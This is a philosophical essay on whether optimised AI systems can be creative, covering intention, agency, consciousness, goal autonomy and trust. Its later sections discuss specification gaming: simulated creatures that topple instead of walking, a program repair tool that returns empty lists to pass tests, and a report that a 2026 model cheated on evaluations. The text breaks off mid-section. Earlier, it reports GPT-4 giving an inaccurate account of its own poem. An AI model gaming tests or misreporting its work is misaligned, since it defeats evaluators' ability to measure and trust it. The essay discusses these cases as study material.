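It is harder to say what would count as curiosity. A songwriter who only wants to pay the rent may still write a wonderful chorus. Brainard could reply that the songwriter must at least have wondered which chord would sound best. But if that is enough, a program that tries out chords to learn which ones work has something similar. Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress also gives a learner a motive to learn, at least in a functional sense. Requiring curiosity would then exclude an ordinary chatbot but not every possible machine, unless curiosity has to be felt.

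Part of Brainard's case is also out of date. She describes artists as criticising their own work at every stage, and cites researchers who found that GPT-4 had no equivalent of a scratchpad for intermediate steps. Newer models do write out and revise their steps before answering, though this may not be deliberation in her sense.

The psychologist Mark Runco puts the objection more bluntly. In a 2023 article he calls AI pseudo-creative and says that it makes no sense to believe machines have intentions, although people may attribute intentions to them. In *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering*, he similarly writes of the "ostensible creativity of AI". In Haugeland's terms, he thinks AI's creativity is fake, like a diamond made of glass. If real creativity requires intention, Runco's label is correct, but the label gives no further reason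 to think that creativity requires intention.

### Judging only the picture

The psychologist Teresa Amabile takes the opposite view. She wrote in 2020 that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. If they find it novel for its field and appropriate to some task, she argued, we have to accept their judgement.

This rule works for judging products. The spilled painting is as good as an identical one that took a month, and the broken machine's picture is no worse if the machine never makes another. But if we use the same rule to judge makers, the clumsy visitor counts as a creative painter. Pearson and colleagues reject the rule for makers because most experts and laypeople think the process matters at least some of the time. Amabile's view is best understood as a way to judge whether an output is creative, which leaves open whether the system that made it is.

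### Tuned like a guitar

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan describes a kind of case that the spilled paint example leaves out, in which a result is neither planned nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise, though nobody planned that particular sound. He thinks that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, across millions of adjustable values, and that genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. A song can come from that tuning even if Young didn't intend it, and still not be a fluke.

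He cites songwriters in support. Young stops writing as soon as he notices that he is trying to think. Paul Simon tries not to think consciously about what a song should say, because the results are predictable when he does. The idea is old. Bozenhard explains in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that the ancient Greeks regarded poets as a medium through which the Muses spoke, and that in Plato's *Ion* poets can properly compose only what the Muse impels them to.

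These reports show less than Langland-Hassan suggests. Young may not intend a particular line, but he sits down to write a song and decides when to stop. Whether he meets the condition depends on how specific the intention has to be. If artists must intend the exact result, Young often isn't creative, and the requirement also conflicts with Gaut's own ignorance principle. If intending a song of some sort is enough, Young qualifies, but so does someone who types "write me a song" into a chatbot. A defender of the condition needs something in between, such as a series of small choices guided by how the work is going, which describes Young's method and might describe a machine's.

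Using tuning as the test correctly rules out the spilled paint as creative, because nothing had tuned the visitor to spill beautifully, but the test includes too much. The guitar is tuned, but nobody thinks it is creative. The machine that breaks may have been tuned to produce that one picture and nothing else, like a music box with a single tune. Pearson and colleagues similarly object that one success could be a fluke or the first of a series of near-identical copies.

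### One good picture

Pearson and colleagues propose that creativity is an ability. A system is creative if its internal organisation causes it to produce something new and valuable, and would allow it to do so again without relying on chance. We can't usually observe this organisation directly, so we infer it from evidence such as repeated success, results that are neither formulaic nor random, stated intentions, an ability to explain the work afterwards, knowledge of what the system was built for, and how it responds to obstacles. None of these is necessary. Intentions matter because they are good evidence of ability, especially in people, not because creativity consists of them.

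For example, suppose an engineer finds a machine of unknown design. One in a hundred such machines makes a good picture half the time, and the rest throw paint about and succeed once in a thousand attempts. When her machine's first picture is good, the probability that it is capable rises from 1% to about 83%. If its second picture is good too, the probability is above 99.9%. But if the machine breaks after the first picture, the probability stays at about 83%.

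This explains why the breakdown bothers us. Pearson and colleagues say we wouldn't call such a machine creative, but by their own account this is too strong. After breaking down, the machine can't show its ability again, but it may still have had it. They recognise this in the case of Emily Brontë, who published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*. She planned it and overcame many obstacles while writing it, so they infer she could have written others if she had lived longer. The engineer could look for similar evidence in the machine's records. If it had tried and abandoned twelve compositions before finishing the thirteenth, the picture probably wasn't a fluke.

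The visitor to the studio fails this test, because knocking over the paints a hundred more times would almost certainly make a hundred messes.

The earth's crust is a harder case. It keeps producing diamonds by processes that aren't simply random. Pearson and colleagues seem to exclude it by requiring the process to be goal-directed. But they also use "goal-directed" to mean non-random, and they count evolution as creative because of its track record while calling it blind. If evolution qualifies without a goal, it isn't clear why the crust doesn't. Requiring a goal would make some kind of agency part of the definition after all.

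Their answer to the argument from praise is more successful. They suggest that "creative" expresses approval of an ability because it tends to give us good things. We usually praise a person for this ability, but we can approve of it in a machine without thinking that the machine deserves anything, much as we approve of a sharp knife. They admit that calling a torturer's inventions creative is an important exception.

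### Agency without mental states

If creativity requires some kind of agency, it might be a simple kind. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2025) argues that the usual reasons for requiring agency don't justify requiring intentional action, which people generally think involves mental states such as beliefs and desires. She thinks a minimal teleological account is enough, in which an agent's behaviour is directed at an end.

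The spill doesn't count as creative because it wasn't directed at making a painting. The machine's process was, so the machine can count as creative with its first picture, whether or not it breaks afterwards. Gaut's tree is a harder case because a tree grows towards light. Helliwell could reply that the canopy is directed at catching light and is elegant only as a side effect. But that reply might also exclude a chatbot that writes a fine poem while directed at high ratings, so she needs an account of which end a process is directed at. A houseplant that turns towards the window hasn't done anything praiseworthy, so minimal agency also seems unlikely to satisfy Paul and Stokes.

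### An argument that stalls

Critics are likely to say that what Helliwell describes isn't real agency, because real agency requires consciousness. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, discussed this exchange in a 2026 paper. According to Pearson and colleagues, he pointed out that supporters of artificial creativity can deny that agency requires consciousness without weakening their position, and that the result is a "dialectical stalemate".

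The critic argues that creativity requires agency, that agency requires consciousness, and that machines aren't conscious. The supporter denies that agency requires consciousness. To defend that claim, the critic would need an example of something that acts without being conscious and clearly isn't an agent. A sophisticated machine is the obvious candidate, but the two already disagree about whether it is an agent. Wong finds in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the wider literature on whether artificial systems can act is split between sceptics and believers, with little systematic discussion of the issue.

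Even if the supporter conceded that creativity requires consciousness, the critic would still have to show that machines aren't conscious. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, argues that we don't have the evidence to say either way, so the only justifiable position is not to take sides. Biological theories of consciousness make it doubtful that a machine could be conscious, while functional theories make it more plausible. According to the University of Cambridge, he thinks a valid test will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. So if creativity does require consciousness, we should conclude only that we don't know whether today's machines are creative, but Runco goes further and charges them with pseudo-creativity.

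### What people call creative

Both sides appeal to how people talk. Paul and Stokes think nobody would sensibly call a sunset creative, and Pearson and colleagues reply that people increasingly call AI creative. They counted how often the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in Google's collection of scanned books and in a large collection of online news. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017 and also rose recently in the news.

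Pearson and colleagues call this suggestive but not conclusive, since somebody who writes "there is no such thing as creative AI" adds to the count. The phrase can also mean AI used for creative work, just as a paintbrush is a creative tool. People also began to write about AI much more often. If books mention AI ten times as often as before and call it creative in the same small share of cases, "creative AI" will become ten times as common without any change of attitude. Dividing by all mentions of AI would fix this. The published news figures are absolute counts, so they can also rise because the collection contains more news. Both sets of results stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

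Surveys are more direct because they ask people what they think. In a 2022 survey, Moruzzi found that people rated artificial agents significantly lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This gives the intentional agency condition some support because it suggests that people connect the two qualities. But Pearson and colleagues note that it doesn't show that people decide about agency first and creativity second. Someone generally impressed by machines might rate them higher for both.

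Pearson and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe that AI was conscious. If many of those people call AI creative, they can't be treating consciousness as a requirement for creativity. To find out, researchers would have to ask each person whether AI is conscious and whether it is creative, and then whether learning that a system has no experiences would change their answer about creativity.

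Even a clear result would have limited force, because usage is good evidence of what people mean by a word, but that meaning can change. According to Bozenhard, people long credited creation to the gods, and the English word "creativity" apparently dates only from 1875, when the literary historian Adolphus William Ward used it to describe Shakespeare's poetry. People now readily call Homer creative, though nothing about Homer has changed.

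### Choosing the rhyme first

Much of this debate assumes that no current AI could meet the condition. Pearson and colleagues write that AI systems appear unable to represent their target outputs, even approximately, or to desire them, before producing them. The claim about representation concerns what happens inside the model, so researchers can test it. It seems natural for a language model because such a model writes one word or part of a word at a time.

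In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, published such a test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second.

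When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. An active feature might have had no effect on the line, but these changes show that the model represented the last word in advance and that this representation shaped the words leading up to it.

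This refutes the general claim that language models can't represent any part of an output before producing it, but it doesn't show that they always do. The Anthropic team said that its methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Later in 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They found that it improvised on the same kind of poem instead of planning the rhyme, and that on programming tasks it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

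Choosing a rhyme is also a small part of planning a poem, and a system can represent a result without wanting it. A car's navigation system represents the destination before it gives the first direction, but hardly anyone thinks it wants to arrive. The rabbit experiment is good evidence of the right kind of process for someone like Helliwell, who requires only behaviour directed at an end. It also removes one argument against machine creativity for those who require a conscious goal, but it doesn't show whether machines are conscious.

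### Jefferson's sonnet

Perhaps we could reason in the other direction and treat creative work as a sign of consciousness. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until its own thoughts and feelings, rather than "the chance fall of symbols", led it to write a sonnet or a concerto, and it knew that it had done so. A sonnet alone would not have satisfied him, because he also required that it have the right cause, which readers can't determine from the text.

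Turing replied in 1950 that, on Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He suggested questioning the machine instead, as an examiner would, for example by asking why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and whether a spring day would do as well. If it kept giving sensible answers, he expected Jefferson to stop calling it an easy contrivance.

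Machines can now give such answers, but the answers are weaker evidence than Turing hoped. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had just written. It gave a fluent list of its artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. The mistake shows that a model can give a convincing explanation that doesn't match the poem, let alone the way the model wrote it. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no reasons, because people also misreport why they did things.

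A later experiment, described by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), comes closer to Jefferson's demand that the machine know what it had written. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, an accident like the spilled paint in Gaut's story, and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if he had also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text. Lindsey found such abilities unreliable and didn't claim that they show consciousness.

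Some researchers connect creativity with consciousness. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites a review of tests for artificial consciousness in which creativity is one of 14 central features. Zarkadakis (2026), in *General Artificial Intelligence needs Consciousness*, says that human creativity is rooted in high-level consciousness, so machines that are intelligent but not conscious cannot achieve it.

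If Zarkadakis is right, it seems to follow that a creative machine must be conscious. But how we establish that a machine is creative depends on what "creative" means. If it means producing original and effective work, we can check that without knowing anything about consciousness. But then we can't assume that all creative things are conscious, because machines may be the first exceptions. If it means doing such work consciously, then every creative thing is conscious by definition, but we have to know that a machine is conscious before we can call it creative. The argument seems to work only if "creative" changes its meaning partway through. Langland-Hassan thinks that consciousness is also the real obstacle to agreement in disputes about imagination, because once we are convinced that a machine is conscious, it is hard to deny that its work is creative.

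We can use the sonnet as evidence without this circular reasoning by asking how likely an unconscious machine would be to write it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a machine is conscious, and that a conscious machine would write a good sonnet 90% of the time. If an unconscious machine would write one only 10% of the time, a good sonnet should raise your estimate to 50%. But if an unconscious machine would write one 80% of the time, your estimate should rise only to about 11%.

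In 1949 a good sonnet from a machine would have been astonishing, and the lower figure might have seemed reasonable. A modern language model has learned from a huge number of human poems, and developers have tuned it to write what readers like, so we should expect good sonnets from it whether or not it is conscious. But nobody can measure how often unconscious machines write good sonnets without knowing which machines are unconscious. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a living brain will count every machine sonnet so far as the work of an unconscious machine, while someone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough would have to look for that organisation inside the machine, and the sonnet would add little to what they found.

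## Must the goal be the system's own?

Someone can accept that creativity needs neither intention nor consciousness and still deny that an optimised machine is creative. A bricklayer who follows the drawings for a cathedral may be very skilled, but people credit the architect with the design. If a designer gives a machine its objective, the creativity may likewise be the designer's.

Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, says the greatest rhetorical challenge for people who build creative software is that a sceptic can always call a program just a fancy tool for expressing its programmer's creativity. He also thinks the choice of problems separates greater creativity from lesser. This makes the objection more serious, since people usually choose a machine's problems.

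### Creative autonomy

Jennings says that a system has creative autonomy if it meets three criteria:

- **Autonomous evaluation:** the system can judge a work without consulting anyone while it forms its opinion. It may have asked for opinions earlier and stored them.
- **Autonomous change:** it starts and guides changes to its own standards. Nobody tells it when to change them, how to do so, or whether the new ones are acceptable.
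- **Non-randomness:** neither its judgements nor its changes of standard are purely random, although it may settle a conflict between two standards at random or test small random changes.

The melody program meets the evaluation criterion because it scores every tune itself, but its scoring rule never changes. Karl Sims's graphics program does not meet the criterion because it relies on a person to choose.

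Jennings argues that a developer should protect a program's autonomy by exposing it to many people's tastes, not by isolating it from them. Human creators arrive at their own style by responding to many other people, while a program that learns from a single critic can only repeat that critic's standards. He sketches a program that records what each critic likes, gives some critics more weight than others, and blends their opinions to form its own. This does not yet give the program independent taste, so he adds a kind of pride, meaning that the program remembers its greatest successes and does not allow a large drop in their average rating.

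Suppose the program gives its mentor's ratings three-quarters of the weight and another critic's one quarter. Its highest-rated tune has a long last note. The mentor would rate the tune 9 and the other critic 5, so the program rates it 8. Then the mentor strongly criticises a very similar tune, and the program infers that he would now give the first tune only 3, so its own rating of that tune falls to 3.5. The program must keep an accurate record of the mentor's taste, so it can't ignore the change, but it can add a standard of its own that gives 4.5 extra points for a long last note. From then on it favours long last notes whatever either critic thinks.

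With a single critic, this would achieve little, because the critic could keep giving extreme and inconsistent ratings until the program's standards suited him. In a group where everyone learns from several others, no one could easily steer the program this way, and it might be impossible to say who had started a new style.

Jennings had not tested this, and he leaves open whether freedom from manipulation is the same as autonomy. It probably isn't, since a cork in a choppy sea has no purpose even though no single wave controls it. He also concedes that his program changes its standards only in reaction to other people, whereas human creators sometimes do so on their own initiative. And the programmer has arguably told the program to change its standards whenever its pride is at risk.

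### Asking "why?" until the answers run out

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, imagine questioning a program that must always answer truthfully. Their example is Colton's program The Painting Fool, which has painted portraits of visitors in a mood derived from newspaper articles. If a visitor asks why it painted her that way, it can cite the article. If she asks why it was reading the newspaper, it has to say that its programmer told it to. The programmer did so to give it an interesting backstory, which it needs in order to appear more creative. The answers lead from the program to its designer and end in a circle, because the program is acting creatively in order to seem creative.

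Colton and Michael Cook later found a way for software to invent its own preferences, such as a liking for certain colours. The software can then answer one more of the visitor's questions truthfully, but the visitor can still ask where the preferences came from. Intrinsic motivation has the same problem, since a program rewarded for learning is curious only because somebody chose that reward.

To end the questioning, Guckelsberger and colleagues look to living things. Unlike a stone, a living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it will cease to exist. Some changes are therefore good or bad for the cell without anyone assigning them a value. Following Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, they propose two conditions for a system to have goals of its own. It must create and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and it must detect when it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and move away from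 that limit. If it meets a new threat with a new response that keeps it going, they call this adaptive creativity. The response is new, and it is valuable to the system itself.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does not qualify, because its existence doesn't depend on what it does. It can sit with a flat battery for a year and then work again. De Jaegher (2025), in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, similarly argues that AI in general is not alive and has no will to survive, and that creativity comes from things mattering.

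Survival does end the questions, but it is far from explaining why anyone writes a sonnet. A poet who spends her food money on paper cares about something other than staying alive. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hypothesise that more complex creativity could develop from the simple kind. They also accept that, on their account, every living thing can be creative. Gaut's oyster would therefore have a better claim to creativity than any current computer program, which many people will find hard to believe.

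It is also unclear how an engineer could build such a system without choosing its goal. One of their candidates is an agent that maximises its empowerment, which is roughly how much its actions can affect what it senses later. They describe empowerment as a proxy for the agent's ability to survive. But a designer has again picked a number for a machine to increase, and the visitor can ask why. They could reasonably reply that a goal belongs to a system if it serves the system's own continued existence, no matter who installed it. They would then have to give up the idea that a goal from a designer can never be the machine's own.

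### A player who can refuse to play

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a creative mind can't have a fixed objective. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) attributes every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 to narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a goal that never changes. An artificial general intelligence, by which he means a machine that can think as people do, could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to, abandon a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He concludes that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

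David Deutsch gives a short argument for this in a TNO interview, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He says nobody can specify in advance how such a machine should behave, because anyone who could would already have the answer. But a mathematician can specify exactly what would count as a proof of a conjecture without having one, and Lean can check whether a proof meets that specification. The argument works better for a new kind of music, where nobody knows beforehand what success would sound like.

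Training with a fixed objective might produce a creative mind even if such a mind has no fixed goal. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people, some of whom take vows of celibacy. Deutsch himself considers whether a thinking machine could evolve from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that a successful experiment would cause vast suffering, not that success is impossible.

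A system's ability to reject a goal would also be difficult to test. A chatbot can already invent a new game when asked, but then it is following an instruction. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches disobedience, with daily lessons and a final exam. Any pupil who attended and passed would have been obedient. A developer who rewarded a model for refusing its instructions would have the same problem.

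Obedience doesn't prove that a system lacks creativity. In Deutsch's account of prehistory, people were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years, but their cultures suppressed it so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. This is speculative, but if he is right, an observer could easily have concluded that these people had no creativity.

### Changing the problem

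A less extreme demand is that a machine be able to revise the problem it starts with. The engineer Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, lists ten requirements, two of which bear directly on goals. A creative machine must identify for itself what is wrong or missing in a situation, not just receive tasks from people. It must also rescope, which means responding to what happens by changing what it pays attention to and what it treats as a problem. Zeng regards rescoping as the main difference between creativity and routine optimisation.

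For example, a machine asked to keep a parked bicycle's saddle dry could go on improving covers forever. A machine that rescopes might detect that the chain is rusting too and suggest a roof over the bicycle rack. Somebody else set the original task, but Zeng says that people may assign the machine's goal. He doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to have a wish of its own.

He finds that current agents only partly meet the requirements. They can repeatedly plan, act and check the results, but people still frame the problem. A program that rewrites its own code may do so only to score better on a task that somebody set in advance.

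The requirement is useful, but Zeng does not say how much a machine has to change. One of his partial illustrations is software that divides a shape into small four-sided pieces for engineering calculations. After cutting off each piece, it works on the new boundary. This changes what the software examines next, but it never checks whether the shape needs dividing. If that were enough to count as rescoping, the melody program would rescope too, because each round starts from the melody that the previous round ended with.

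Two other requirements concern ethics and living well with people. They seem to imply that a machine could not be genuinely creative if it devised ingenious instruments of torture. This confuses whether a machine is creative with whether anyone should want it.

### Speaking without a prompt

The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a different demand, which develops an observation René Descartes made in 1637. Descartes thought that a machine could utter words in response to being acted on, but could never arrange them to reply fittingly to whatever people said. In Chomsky's version, ordinary speech has three features. It is unbounded, because people can keep producing new sentences. It is stimulus-free, because nothing in the surroundings fixes what a person will say. Yet it is also appropriate, because others recognise that the words suit the situation. A parrot's squawk and a random string of words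 each lack at least one of these features.

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* applies this to language models. It separates productivity, the ability to generate new structures, from creativity, the free and appropriate use of that ability. On this view, even a new mathematical result from a language model shows only productivity, because the model always produces an output when given an input and does nothing otherwise.

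The argument relies on Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. A woman looking out at the rain might mention the weather, her bicycle saddle or an old film, or she might say nothing. Skinner could name the stimulus only after hearing what she said, so naming it would explain very little. A language model's stimulus is easier to identify, because the prompt is known before the reply.

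But the prompt explains much less than this suggests. If the prompt is "write a poem about anything", we can predict that a model will reply, but hardly what the poem will say. Someone who pointed to the prompt to explain a particular line would be in much the same position as Skinner. A full explanation of the line would have to include the model's internal workings, and the same is presumably true of the woman and her remark.

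*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* replies that complicated internal causes would not explain how people choose words that fit the situation. But it concedes that science might one day explain ordinary language use. If that happened, it would be strange to conclude that Shakespeare had not been creative.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, is a test case. Agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days, and some discussed forming unions or founding a religion called Crustafarianism. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* denies that this was free behaviour, because people had to register their agents and direct them to post on specific subjects, and a "heartbeat" function regularly prompted them to take part. The instructions about subjects are a good reason to doubt that the agents acted freely. The heartbeat is a weaker reason because, like a novelist's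 deadline, it affects when an agent writes more than what it writes.

### A commissioned portrait

People don't choose all their own goals either. Evolution gave them their appetites, parents and teachers shaped their tastes, and patrons often tell artists what to make. Jennings acknowledges that human creators' standards come partly from other people, as do Guckelsberger and colleagues. The parity reply is that if goals from elsewhere prevent a machine from being creative, they should prevent people from being creative too.

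In 1954, members of both Houses of Parliament commissioned the artist Graham Sutherland to paint Winston Churchill for his eightieth birthday. Sutherland chose neither the sitter nor the occasion, but nobody would say the portrait expressed Parliament's creativity. A person who takes on somebody else's objective can still deserve the creative credit, so the objection about the machine's designer is too strong.

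Churchill hated Sutherland's portrait of him. Sutherland had evidently followed his own standard at the risk of displeasing the sitter. He could also have turned down the commission, or decided afterwards that Churchill was right and painted his next subject differently. An image generator makes many choices that its user didn't specify, but it applies the standards it learned in training, and it will apply the same ones for the next user unless a developer retrains it.

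The parity reply therefore answers a complaint about where a goal came from, but not one about what the system can do with it. Sutherland could keep revising his taste, even though it also came from somewhere.

### A program that rewrites its scoring rule

A programmer could try to give the melody program this ability by letting it change its scoring rule as well as its melody, and keep any change that raises the score. Suppose it has a tune that scores ten. If it raises the bonus for ending on the home note from three points to four, the same tune scores eleven. It can keep raising the bonus indefinitely, and after a thousand such changes the tune scores 1,010 with all its notes unchanged. The program now has a rule that nobody gave it, but it is no closer to having a taste in music.

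The programmer could add a second scorer to judge the rules. For instance, the program could keep a new rule only if a model of listeners' preferences gives the resulting tunes a high score. The program might then develop standards that surprise the programmer. It would arguably meet Jennings's three criteria, since it judges its own tunes, changes its rule without outside instructions and doesn't do so at random. But Zeng's warning would also apply, because the programmer chose the second scorer and it never changes. Franceschelli and Musolesi see a similar limit in agents that modify themselves. Such agents need tasks where a computer can measure whether a change helped, and they improve only according to those measurements.

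If the program could also rewrite its second scorer, it would need a third to judge the result, and so on. Revising a standard seems to require a further standard. Jennings raises this regress for transformational creativity, where a search through sets of rules needs an objective, and a search for a better objective needs another. He asks what the ultimate objective could be.

His own answer is that it emerges from the interactions between creators, so no individual has to have it. Guckelsberger and colleagues end the regress with survival. Deutsch denies that there is an ultimate objective. He thinks objectives are ideas like any others, which people create and improve as they search.

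Deutsch's answer fits creative work best. Suppose a songwriter wants her choruses to be surprising and easy to sing. When a surprising chorus turns out to be unsingable, she settles for less surprise. A year later she is bored with her songs and accepts choruses that are harder to sing. She has used each standard to correct the other, and neither is ultimate.

A program could revise its goals too, with several scorers that each sometimes overrule and adjust the others. A fixed procedure for revising goals isn't the same as a fixed goal, though a critic might say that the code for adjusting the scorers is the real, fixed standard. Deutsch himself allows that a creative mind could be a deterministic program, one whose code and inputs completely determine its steps.

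The regress doesn't show a difference between machines and people in any case. If people have an ultimate standard that they can't revise, then having one doesn't rule out creativity. If people don't have one, the regress gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't do without one too. Someone could still argue that people have a kind of free will that no program can have, and *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* does connect creativity with free will. But that argument would apply to every program, whether or not anyone had optimised it.

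### What today's agents can do

Franceschelli and Musolesi separate two kinds of creativity that these arguments often mix. Functionalist creativity concerns the observable qualities of a result, such as novelty, value and surprise. Ontological creativity concerns how the result came about, including the process, the surroundings and the maker. Nature has functionalist but not ontological creativity, since a shell can be beautiful and original although no agent designed it.

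They think agents have functionalist creativity, though not in its transformational form. Agents also have two parts of ontological creativity that a language model alone lacks. An agent can evaluate a draft and keep working until the draft meets its standard, and it can respond to other agents and to changes in its surroundings.

Franceschelli and Musolesi identify three remaining gaps. Agents have no interest in a task for its own sake, their experiences make no lasting change to the underlying model, and they lack intentions and personal traits. As part of the last gap, they say an agent can choose its next action but can't refuse to respond. A chatbot can write that it won't help, but it still has to write something. This limit seems minor, because a developer could easily let the chatbot return a blank page, and that would hardly make it freer. It matters more whether a system can reconsider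 its reasons for refusing.

Applied to the demands in this debate, the distinction gives roughly these results:

| Demand | Kind of creativity | Do today's agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce new, valuable and surprising results | Functionalist | Yes, but not clearly of the transformational kind |
| Judge their own work | Ontological | Yes, mostly by standards from training or instructions |
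| Change their own standards | Ontological | Sometimes within a task, but seldom lastingly |
| Revise the frame of a problem | Ontological | Partly, though people usually supply the frame |
| Reject a goal for reasons of their own | Ontological | They can decline requests, but their reasons may only reflect training |
| Act without an identifiable stimulus | Ontological | Probably not, though the test is unclear |
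| Base their values on their own survival | Ontological | No |

Whether a system can change its own standards depends on what counts as a lasting change. Suppose an agent that writes stories notices that it has again named a character Elara, so it adds a reminder to its notes to avoid the name, then reads and follows the reminder when it writes its next story. Franceschelli and Musolesi give such memories little weight because the same unchanged model processes them. But Jennings's criteria don't specify where a system must keep its standards, and a forgetful novelist might also keep hers in a notebook.

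If nobody had told the agent to review its habits, the note would be a small example of autonomous change. Researchers could look for larger examples by having agents write for several months, with notes but no instructions to revise their standards, and then checking whether the standards had changed in ways that the original instructions and readers' comments don't explain. They would also have to compare several copies of the same agent, because a new style that every copy drifted towards would probably be a habit from training. Even if the copies drifted differently, the researchers would still have to rule out chance. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that developers should want the most independent version of such an agent, because one that set its own goals might stop being useful or escape human control.

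## Can a creative optimiser be trusted?

A system that finds unexpected ways to reach a given goal is hard to control, even if it has no goals of its own. Yet finding such ways is much of what people want from a creative machine. Trusting a system means relying on it without checking every step, so people need to know what they can count on when they can't foresee the steps.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable win

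In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about AI and plays about two games of chess a year, imagines playing against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He can't predict Kasparov's exact moves, because if he could, he could make those moves himself and play at least as well. But he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

He also knows something about the moves. He would guess, for example, that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate. Suppose he writes down a probability for every legal move in every position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the computer's next move is then identical to his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer.

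Suppose Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 20% to moves that look bad to him, and that over many games Kasparov plays such moves 20% of the time. Kasparov and the computer will then be equally unpredictable, each surprising Yudkowsky about eight times in a 40-move game. Kasparov's surprises will mostly be strong moves that help him win in ways Yudkowsky missed, while the computer's will mostly be blunders.

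*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. Yudkowsky's informal argument is narrower, because it covers only the exact moves of an opponent who is better than you. Even then there are exceptions, since anyone can predict Kasparov's move when he has only one legal option.

A skilled player's result is easier to predict than her moves, but only if you know what she is trying to do. In a variant called losing chess, you win by getting rid of all your pieces. A visitor who mistakes it for ordinary chess might see a champion give away her queen and expect checkmate to follow, but she goes on to give away everything else. Knowing that she is skilled makes him more confident in the wrong prediction.

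To trust a creative optimiser, you also have to be able to accept the outcome it will produce. Yudkowsky knows Kasparov will beat him at chess, but that doesn't help him avoid losing.

### Falling over at high speed

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network to control its joints, and its score was its average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

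Falling over works because the score measures movement, not walking. If a rigid 10-metre tower topples sideways, its centre moves about 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A creature that shuffles at 0.3 metres per second scores lower. Sims fixed the problem by letting the creatures settle before he started measuring.

Another case in the collection concerns GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving changes to their code. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

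This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Correcting the objective may not stop it. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures for jumping. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This time some evolved into long poles with heavy heads. They still couldn't jump, but they scored nearly ten times higher by tipping over and swinging their feet into the air.

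Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often gaming happens, though they think gaming is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises researchers. The stories also come from older and much simpler systems than today's agents, but they show that a high score can be predictable even when the intended behaviour is not. Sims could safely have bet that his creatures would reach a high average speed, but not that they would do so by walking, as he had in mind.

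### Eleven hours or 270

The same gap now makes it hard to measure what the most advanced models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

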